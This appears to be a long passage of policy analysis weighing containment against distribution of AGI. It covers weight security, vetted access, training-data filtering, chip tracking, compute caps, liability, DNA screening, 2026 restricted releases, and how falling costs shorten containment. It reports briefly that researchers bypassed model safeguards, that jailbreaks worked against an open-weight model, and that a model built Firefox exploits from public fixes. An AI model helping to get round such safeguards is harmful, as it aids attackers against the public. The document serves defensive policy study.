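- They keep up with every improvement that users make to the AGI, for as long as people have it.
- Nobody can use the AGI to find a cheap weapon against which no defence is possible.
- Ordinary people can afford to run the AGI, since otherwise its power stays with the owners of data centres.

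Realistic exercises could provide some evidence about the state of the defences, but they could not rule out the existence of a weapon that has no defence. They also could not easily show that the defences are reliable enough for the worst cases, where defenders can miss only about one capable attacker in 80,000.

The argument from freedom counts against demanding such proof in advance, but it is weaker for a release that no government can undo.

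The two strategies also fail differently. A leak spreads AGI without permission, but doesn't kill anyone by itself. The risk is therefore the chance of a leak multiplied by the chance that a leak leads to catastrophe. Klotz and Sylvester made this kind of calculation for viruses. In their worst case, they multiplied a 91% chance of an escape by a 30% chance that it would start a pandemic, which gave a 27% chance of a pandemic.

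Suppose that distributing AGI would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe within ten years. If five holders contained it instead, each with a 2% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak in that time would be 64%. If a leak were as dangerous as a deliberate release, the chance of catastrophe under containment would be about 13%, ignoring anything the holders themselves might do. But if people relied on containment and neglected their defences, so that a leak brought a 40% chance of catastrophe, the total would be about 26%, and distribution would be safer. With these figures, containment is safer only if the chance of catastrophe after a leak is below about 31%.

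## Which measures could provide those guarantees?

Governments and AI companies already use weak versions of most of the measures that containment would need. No single measure meets all seven requirements, so any containment strategy has to combine several.

### Protecting the weights from theft

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organization RAND. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

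1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attacks.
3. Cybercrime syndicates, and employees who turn against the company.
4. The most capable state hacking agencies, in most of their standard operations.
5. The same agencies, in most of the operations to which they give top priority.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3 in the first half of 2026. Going higher takes money, time and a willingness to inconvenience staff. Anthropic has adopted one level 4 measure by letting its computers run only approved programs, so an intruder can't start their own. The company also limits how fast data can leave its network. Cutting the speed from one gigabit to one megabit per second would increase the time needed to copy a one-terabyte file from two hours to about 93 days, which gives security staff time to notice a theft. The limit can't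 be too strict, because a hosted AGI has to send out answers all day.

Not every company aims for the top of the scale. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's policy recommended only level 2 for models that could help people make certain weapons of mass destruction, while acknowledging that a leak of those models' weights could be "highly damaging". It recommended level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but said the whole field would have to adopt that standard. A company that did so alone would bear the cost while its rivals' models remained easy to steal. Some developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* noted that Anthropic was then the only company that said it wanted to stop states from stealing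 its models, and that it didn't seem to be on track to do so in time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider it implausible to secure model weights against a superpower. They write that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Such security would require removing these researchers, which would send talent abroad, and moving the remaining staff to an isolated site. The three would settle for stopping well-funded terrorists and employees who believe that everyone is entitled to the weights.

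By the end of 2025, nobody had confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights, but weights have leaked after developers gave them to selected outsiders. Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Companies have also lost other secrets. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and that in early 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed information about Mythos Preview and the source code of its programming tool Claude Code.

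Good security could therefore keep an AGI from most criminals, but probably not from a determined superpower. A state that stole the weights would have a reason to keep them secret, since publishing them would give away its advantage. The theft would still add another holder who might lose them.

### Vetted access

A company that hosts an AGI can give the public a restricted version and lift some restrictions for people it has vetted. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the rules for hazardous biological materials, which laboratories can obtain only with a good reason and official permission.

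Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most cybersecurity work because attackers could use the same help. Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes three tiers:

- **Defense** covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
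- **Red Team** adds authorized attacks on an organization's own systems. Only organizations can apply.
- **Specialized** has the fewest restrictions, and is for a small group authorized to test systems such as power grids and interbank payments. Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

Even careless vetting would reduce the danger by reducing the number of users. Suppose 1,000 organizations each give 50 employees access to an AGI. If one person in ten million would attempt mass murder, the expected number of attackers among these 50,000 people is 0.005, compared with 800 if everyone on Earth had access. The real number would be higher than 0.005, because attackers would try to join the group or borrow an account from someone in it.

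Everyone outside the group still uses the same model with its safeguards in place. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it routed certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. It did the same with requests that could help a rival copy Claude Fable 5.

Such filters work only while they are on, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that the company disclosed in August 2026. Safeguards also vary between developers, and an attacker can choose the weakest. The research group FAR.AI gives this reason for comparing companies' defences in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

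### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can search the training data for suspicious documents and delete them before training begins. A model that never learned much about dangerous viruses has less to reveal, even if someone with access to its weights removes its refusals, which is easy to do. Filtering the data is therefore one of the few measures that still offer protection after the weights leak.

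In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and other organizations trained several small language models on data filtered in this way. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information if it was included in a prompt.

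That weakness would matter much more in an AGI. A human expert who knows no virology can learn it from textbooks and papers, and a system that matches experts could presumably do the same if a user uploaded them. Filtering could still keep the system from learning information that is hard to find elsewhere.

A developer could train an AGI for the public without the dangerous material, then train a second copy on that material for licensed laboratories. Gene therapy companies would get the help that Nielsen says they need, and a leak of the public version would do less harm. The developer would have to guard the second copy more carefully than the first.

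### Tracking and restricting chips

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, so that officials know where each one is. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were there, and sealed cameras would monitor them between visits. When an owner declared a chip obsolete, somebody would have to verify that it had been destroyed, so that nobody could secretly resell it.

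The chips could also help enforce the rules. A computer at a known location can send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because networks cause delays. However, several such computers could establish which country it is in. Other features could make a chip stop working unless its manufacturer regularly renewed its permission, or prevent it from connecting to unapproved chips. Manufacturers could add some of these features to existing chips through software updates.

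These controls are mainly meant to stop outsiders from building an equivalent AGI. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their chip features would reduce smuggling but not end it, and a country that makes its own chips can leave the features out.

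Hendrycks and colleagues also expect inspectors to find secret data centres easily in satellite images. That is plausible for a site with tens of thousands of chips and its own power station, but not for a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building. Chip controls would therefore do little to stop someone from running a stolen AGI on a modest scale.

### Capping training compute

Governments could ban training any model with more than a certain amount of compute. Laws already use compute thresholds for milder purposes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties.

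A lower cap is harder to enforce because smaller training runs need fewer chips. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, of which a large training run might use 40%. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes only about 290 chips over the same period. A low cap keeps the world further from AGI, but inspectors have to watch many more buildings.

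The strictest well-known proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft agreement that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the cap, so smaller, unmonitored groups of chips could not easily be used to break the rule. By Aguirre's estimate, the leading models of early 2025 were trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the draft would allow.

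Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that a cap on training compute would slow progress, but developers could get around it. Researchers keep finding methods that need less compute. Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute somebody else has already used, and an existing model can often do better if it gets more time to reason.

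A cap would also apply regardless of a model's purpose. It would stop a large model meant only for weather forecasting but allow a small one designed by somebody who wanted to make weapons.

### Making developers pay for harm

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that officials could write good rules for safeguards, because the best methods may change every year and most agencies lack the expertise. They propose a law that presumes a developer is partly responsible if somebody uses its AI to cause great harm, for example by making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then have a financial reason to keep improving its safeguards without waiting for new rules.

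Liability works well for harms a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It has a financial reason to spend up to $100 million a year on preventing the disaster, about a hundredth of what would be justified for society. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers have limits too. In 1957, the US Congress limited the liability of nuclear power companies because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents.

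A court also has to establish whose model the attacker used, which may be impossible if several companies have released similar ones. And a developer of open-weight models in another country may ignore the judgment. Liability could improve safeguards against fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, but it would not come close to guaranteeing against a catastrophe.

### Controlling physical ingredients

An attacker who gets past every restriction on AI may still have to buy materials, such as DNA for a biological weapon. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is.

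This measure works whether the attacker got help from a contained AGI, a leaked one or a textbook. It reduces the chance that a leak leads to catastrophe, though it doesn't make a leak less likely. It would help just as much if governments distributed AGI, so people on both sides of the dispute can support it.

Screening has performed badly so far, as in the test where 36 of 38 companies supplied a sequence from the 1918 influenza virus. AI may make screening even harder. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

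Even excellent screening software only helps if companies use it. If 37 of 38 DNA suppliers screened perfectly, an attacker would only need to find the one that didn't. Laws that cover every supplier and the makers of laboratory DNA printers would close much of this gap, but they wouldn't address cyberattacks.

### Which plans combine these measures?

Several writers have proposed complete plans, which differ mainly in whom they would keep from having advanced AI.

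| Plan | Who could have an AGI | Main means | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's ten steps | Licensed developers | Safety research, audits, licences, control of the chip supply, treaties | Few priorities, numbers or deadlines |
| The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* | Superpowers and their companies, but not terrorists or rogue states | Chip tracking, moderate weight security, vetting, liability | A superpower could lose or publish the weights |
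| Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* | Nobody, if it is autonomous; other kinds under human control | Compute caps, secure hardware, limits on public release | The permitted systems could still help attackers |
| A ban on superintelligence | Not settled, because the ban applies to superintelligence | National laws, then a treaty with chip tracking and inspections | Rivals must agree, and a dangerous AGI might remain legal |

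Suleyman's plan is the broadest. Its steps are technical safety, audits, choke points in the chip supply, responsible makers, better incentives for businesses, government involvement, international alliances, a culture of sharing failures, public movements, and coherence between all of these. The choke points and government licensing would do the most to limit possession. Much of the rest concerns how developers should behave and would not stop someone with bad intentions.

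In Issues in Science and Technology, Mitcham and Fuchs call many of Suleyman's proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". He wants an "Apollo program" for AI safety, but they point out that landing on the Moon was a well-defined engineering task, while making AI safe worldwide is more like ending poverty. They also object to how freely he writes about what "we" must do. Suleyman admits that no such "we" exists, and his ninth step is to create one.

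The steps also don't specify which models need a licence, how secure their weights must be or what to do about a country that refuses to take part. Still, Mitcham and Fuchs accept that the proposals for government regulation and international agreements are more realistic, and see recent European and American efforts to regulate AI as attempts to carry them out.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is more precise because its nonproliferation chapter covers only terrorists and small hostile states. To restrain the superpowers, the paper relies on their threats to sabotage one another's dangerous projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would cooperate on tracking chips out of self-interest, just as the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. They also want an international ban on releasing the weights of any AI that matches an expert virologist.

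That ban is the part of their plan that matters most for who may have AGI, because an AGI would almost certainly match an expert virologist. The threshold may need careful definition, because o3 had already outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions by early 2025. The ban would also depend on every country with a capable developer agreeing to it, because a single government that saw open models as a source of influence could release an AGI to everyone.

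Aguirre would prevent anyone from building a system that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he proposes building "Tool AI" instead, which would stay under human control. He argues that researchers with good tools could achieve nearly everything people want from AGI. Cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but people could build AGI later if someone found a way to guarantee its safety.

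Aguirre's Tool AI includes "passive 'oracles'" that are both smart and general, so his plan could permit a non-autonomous AGI. Because these systems could still help someone with bad intentions, he wants strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public, even with his ban on autonomous AGI. The restrictions would be similar to those on details of nuclear weapons. On whether people could manage powerful tools, he answers "a clear...maybe", and he is more hopeful if the tools stay about as capable as the best systems of early 2025.

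Aguirre also takes seriously the objection that restrictions would concentrate power. He suggests publicly owned AI, payments to the people whose data trained it, and assistants with a legal duty to serve their users. These would distribute the benefits while keeping the weights contained.

In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, says that building a superintelligence would be very good for humanity if people could steer it, but that whoever controlled it would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. MIRI's draft agreement would rely on a coalition led by the United States and China. Since neither trusts the other, inspectors would have to verify where the chips are and how they are being used. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, because such research would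 gradually undermine the cap.

In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the Royal United Services Institute in 2026, former British defence secretary Des Browne proposes that Britain act without waiting for the superpowers, by banning the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then building a coalition of states. A British ban would affect at least one leading developer, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though Google could move the work abroad.

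Browne expects governments to agree because no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control. This is a good argument for banning a machine that would escape its makers' control, but a weaker one for limiting an obedient AGI, because every government would like to have one. States might each insist on having such a system but still agree to keep it from the public, as they have mostly agreed to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists.

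### What did restricted releases achieve in 2026?

The best recent test of these measures is Anthropic's attempt to limit access to its models' strongest cybersecurity abilities to selected organizations. The models were not AGI by most definitions, but Anthropic faced the same problem of helping defenders without also helping attackers.

Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 partners, and Anthropic soon expanded it (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). According to Claims Journal, the partners had found at least 129,000 verified software flaws by July. Anthropic believes the true number is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners. In October, Anthropic (2026) nevertheless wrote that the project had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

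The US government tried a harsher measure in June, after an American company told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, use Mythos or Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models about three weeks after imposing them, according to the German broadcaster DW. DW also reports that officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

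This episode demonstrated the main advantage of a hosted service, because nobody could have turned off a downloaded model worldwide. But customers all over the world lost a product they were paying for, and one of them sued. The legal basis for the shutdown was also uncertain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the department had long advised that using software remotely did not count as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

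Anthropic continued to offer its models in two forms. It released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November to organizations that apply for it, and Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that they are the same underlying model, but only Fable has the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. By the end of the month, verified security teams in the American public sector could use Mythos through a government cloud service, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

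| Requirement | How the restricted releases did |
|---|---|
| The weights stay in | Apparently met. The reported breaches involved use of the model, documents and source code, not weights. |
| Nobody builds an equivalent | Not met. By September, an open-weight Chinese model could reportedly build attack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. |
| Permitted users get no dangerous help | Partly met. Most people faced safeguards, but researchers found a way past them. |
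| The limits cover every state and company | Not met. They covered Anthropic and, for a short time, OpenAI. |
| The limits come before the capability | Mostly met. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview from the day it announced it. |
| The authorities detect breaches in time | Doubtful. Outsiders used Mythos Preview from the first day. |
| The limits last until defences are ready | Not met. Open models caught up before Anthropic judged that the risk had fallen enough. |

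Copying may have helped rivals catch up. American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling restricted systems. The alleged distillation is the largest reported transfer of abilities out of such systems, and it didn't require stealing any weights. The restrictions still gave defenders a lead of several months, which the companies in Mosk's study used well. That helps with software, which people can repair within months, but a much longer lead might be necessary for biology.

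### Withholding a discovery

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before the public, and did not disclose their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also tightened security around their most capable models and began strengthening safeguards to stop those models from helping people develop similar attacks.

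In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published details of two attacks because cryptographers could learn from them and no system in use was at risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on, so publishing the details could have helped criminals before anyone had replaced it.

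The companies seem to have met the requirement to act early, and the announcement gives no sign that the details have leaked. But they could not ensure that nobody else would make the same discovery, since two companies had already made it independently. They acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States also do such research. By making the announcement, they also alerted rivals that there is something to find, much as a sudden ban on nuclear physics would have done in Bostrom's story. However, if they had said nothing, banks and governments would have had less reason to hurry.

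This secret doesn't have to be kept forever, because the danger will end once the whole internet has switched to newer cryptographic standards that don't have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, but the rest of the internet may take longer. A new biological weapon would have to be kept secret indefinitely unless researchers developed a defence against it.

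## How long could containment last?

Keeping an AGI's weights secure doesn't stop other people from training their own, and the cost of doing so falls every year. Limits on who may have AGI therefore become harder to enforce even if the rules and the enforcers stay the same. How long they can last depends mainly on how fast the cost falls and whether other developers give away equally capable models.

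### Why the same ability keeps getting cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost of training to chips that do more calculations per dollar and new training methods that need fewer calculations to get the same result. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5.

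This progress has two effects. The "access effect" is that more people can afford to train a model with a given level of ability. The "performance effect" is that everyone gets a better model for the same money, including the companies that spend the most.

Suppose that the computing needed to train the first AGI costs $1 billion, and that this cost falls threefold each year. It would be $333 million after one year, $37 million after three and about $4 million after five. At first, only governments and very large companies could afford it, but after five years thousands of ordinary businesses could. A company that still spent $1 billion after five years would get a model that would have cost $243 billion to train at the start.

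Large investors therefore tend to stay ahead, unless better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now buys almost no improvement and smaller developers can catch up. The leaders' advantage also gives limited protection against misuse, because someone who wants to make a dangerous virus only needs an AI that is good enough for the task, even if the leaders have better ones.

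A threefold fall each year is close to the historical rate. The ImageNet cost fell nearly fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute a language model needs for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Chips used for AI doubled their calculations per dollar about every two years. Together, these rates imply that the cost falls about fourfold a year.

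| Fall in cost each year | Cost of a $1 billion training run after five years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $31 million | 10 years |
| Threefold | $4 million | 6.3 years |
| Fourfold | $1 million | 5 years |

These rates are based on data that end in 2023, so they are only a guide to how fast costs are falling now. They also exclude spending on salaries, data and failed experiments. And they apply to everyone only if everyone learns about the better methods. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders may have to rediscover what the leading companies know, or take a shortcut such as distillation.

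### How falling costs strain enforcement

In a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models what falling costs do to a government's attempt to keep a dangerous capability from people it doesn't trust:

1. Each person or organization compares the value of the capability with the cost of acquiring it.
2. As the cost falls, more of them find it worth acquiring, even if they want it no more than before.
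3. The government is willing to let only some of them have it, so the gap widens between the number who would acquire it and the number it will tolerate.
4. The government has to stop everyone in that gap. The work grows, and may eventually exceed what it can sustain.

Controls can therefore weaken even if policy doesn't change. They fail only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them, so failure is not inevitable.

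Suppose, for illustration, that ten organizations would pay $1 billion for an AGI, that this number triples each time the price falls by two-thirds, and that inspectors can watch 500 organizations. If the price falls by that much every year, the inspectors will have too many to watch after about three and a half years. Doubling either the cost of training, through export controls, or the number of inspectors would delay this by less than eight months. A tenfold increase in either would delay it by about two years.

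Higher costs mainly affect those who consider the capability barely worth the price. A state that values an AGI at $100 billion will hardly notice if the cost rises from $1 billion to $2 billion. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of people to watch rises. Chips that automatically report their location might be an example, since one office could monitor many more of them than inspectors could visit.

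Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools delay the spread of AGI but may not contain it permanently. Governments should use the delay to control whatever else a person needs to turn the AI's help into harm, because those things may stay scarce after the models become common. For biological weapons, these would include materials such as made-to-order DNA.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

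Today, powerful models spread mainly because developers publish their weights, which gives everyone a copy however much the training cost.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index of test results from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

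This lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI estimates the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In October, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that score between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

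AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a similar estimate in July, putting the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. According to AISI, later tests suggest that the lag has stayed about the same since July, although open-weight models have become much more capable.

### What the lag doesn't measure

The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data. If so, open-weight models are less capable than their public scores suggest.

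An overall score also hides differences between abilities. In AISI's tests, Zhipu's earlier model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cybersecurity tasks but nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack. An open-weight model might catch up in the ability that matters for a weapon well before or after it catches up overall.

A lag in months doesn't directly show how different the models are. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap in scores was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress speeds up, models four months apart will differ by more.

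Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the time between a capability's first appearance and its open release is longer than the measured lag. But defenders benefit from the extra months only if the company warns them or lets them use the private model.

A larger problem is that these measurements show how quickly AI spreads when governments do little to stop it and most developers are free to publish their weights. Enforced containment might last longer. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If Chinese developers had published nothing comparable to Amazon's Ergo, the overall lag on 3 December would have been about six months instead of three.

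*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the effects of open-weight release, suggests that future models should separate the ways a capability can spread, such as leaks, theft, independent development and foreign release, which may each happen at a different rate. Suppose that, on average, a foreign developer would release an equivalent AGI after two years, another group would develop and publish one after five, and thieves would publish a stolen copy after ten. If these events are independent and each is equally likely at any time, the average wait for the first of them is 15 months. Perfect security against theft would extend that wait to only 17 months, while an agreement that prevented foreign releases would extend it to 40 months.

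### What should people do with the delay?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts most of the case for containment. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep such AI from spreading. She thinks the attempt would fail and damage people's freedom.

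Her argument depends on the difference between tracking who is building the most advanced AI and preventing people from using AI to cause harm. A government can do the first by watching the few companies with the largest data centres. But to keep people from using AI to make smallpox, it has to restrict every system above a fixed level of ability, and each year more people can obtain one.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch the large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become both more intrusive and less effective. The amount of uranium needed has not fallen like this, but the hardware needed for a given AI ability has. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch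 AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of leading models within a year.

Toner proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. A government could use this time to help power companies and hospitals improve their cybersecurity, and to plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. To prepare for engineered diseases, it could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and require DNA suppliers to screen orders. Toner describes these as examples rather than expert recommendations.

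One way to lengthen the buffer is to delay the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping new models private for a time. Another is to predict the capability sooner, so that preparations can begin before any model has it. Toner therefore supports some measures that others would call nonproliferation. She observes that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two, which is close to her own position. Her main disagreement is with people who expect restrictions to solve the problem permanently.

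*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for choosing what to do with the time that containment provides. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Adaptation can take the form of avoidance, which makes people less likely to use the capability harmfully, defence, which keeps a harmful use from causing damage, or remedy, which limits the consequences of damage that occurs. For a hospital facing cyberattacks, for example, prosecuting ransomware gangs would be avoidance, repairing the software would be defence, and keeping backups would be remedy.

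The framework helps when time is short because its three kinds of measure take different amounts of time to put in place. A hospital can make offline backups long before it can replace all its old machines, and the backups will help against attacks that nobody predicted. Remedies are much less useful against a disease that kills billions. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI, so a government can pursue both.

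### Are months enough?

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, which began in April 2026, created an adaptation buffer for software that lasted until Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

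Anthropic's partners found thousands of flaws in four months, but that was not enough time to make software safe, partly because repairs can also help attackers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for its security fixes before all users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman, Barry and four other researchers (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 of computing each. A victim would only have had to open a web page for an attacker to read their files and steal saved passwords.

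Mozilla could reduce this danger by delivering updates faster, which is easier than replacing old equipment. Organizations with many old systems have fewer quick options. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic observes that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their tactics in a week.

The buffer also ended before the repairs were finished. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of serious software flaws that became public in October 2026 and strained the specialists who respond to attacks. He sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs, but he expects the number of newly disclosed flaws to take a long time to level off.

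Defences against disease generally take longer. A government might buy a large stock of masks within months, but testing and manufacturing a vaccine took most of a year even for Covid-19. Researchers have been trying to make a universal flu vaccine, another of Toner's examples, for decades, and there is no guarantee that a discovery like that would come within the buffer.

Some delays have little to do with technology. In 2025, Toner judged that the buffer for AI that helps beginners make known viruses had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to having this ability. Software for screening DNA orders already existed, but at the start of 2026 the US government still didn't require its use. Extra time would have achieved little if the government had continued not to require it.

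Months may therefore be enough to repair widely used software, make backups and buy supplies, but most other defences need years. Containment could plausibly provide a few years if it also stopped foreign releases. If five holders each have a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of no leak in three years is 74%.

Toner doubts that even a well-used buffer would be enough if AI advances very quickly. Several new threats could arrive together, during an economic or international crisis. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in public hands much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

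### Would a permanent limit on compute change the answer?

A cap on training compute would hold back the leading developers as well as those trying to catch up. It could extend containment by years, but better training methods would gradually make the cap less effective.

Suppose training an AGI takes 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, and governments permanently cap training at 10²⁴, as MIRI's draft agreement would. To train an AGI within the cap, researchers would have to reduce the requirement a thousandfold, or halve it about ten times. If they kept halving it every eight months, this would take less than seven years. Progress would probably be slower under a cap, because researchers could no longer test new methods on the largest models. If each halving took three years, the cap would work for about 30 years.

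Governments could instead keep lowering the cap. But if the requirement had fallen to 10²⁴ operations and continued to halve every eight months, it would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ after another decade. A single H100 chip could perform that many operations in less than a day. Inspectors would then have to watch individual chips, much as they would have to watch ordinary landowners in Toner's uranium example. The requirement presumably can't fall forever, but nobody knows where it would stop.

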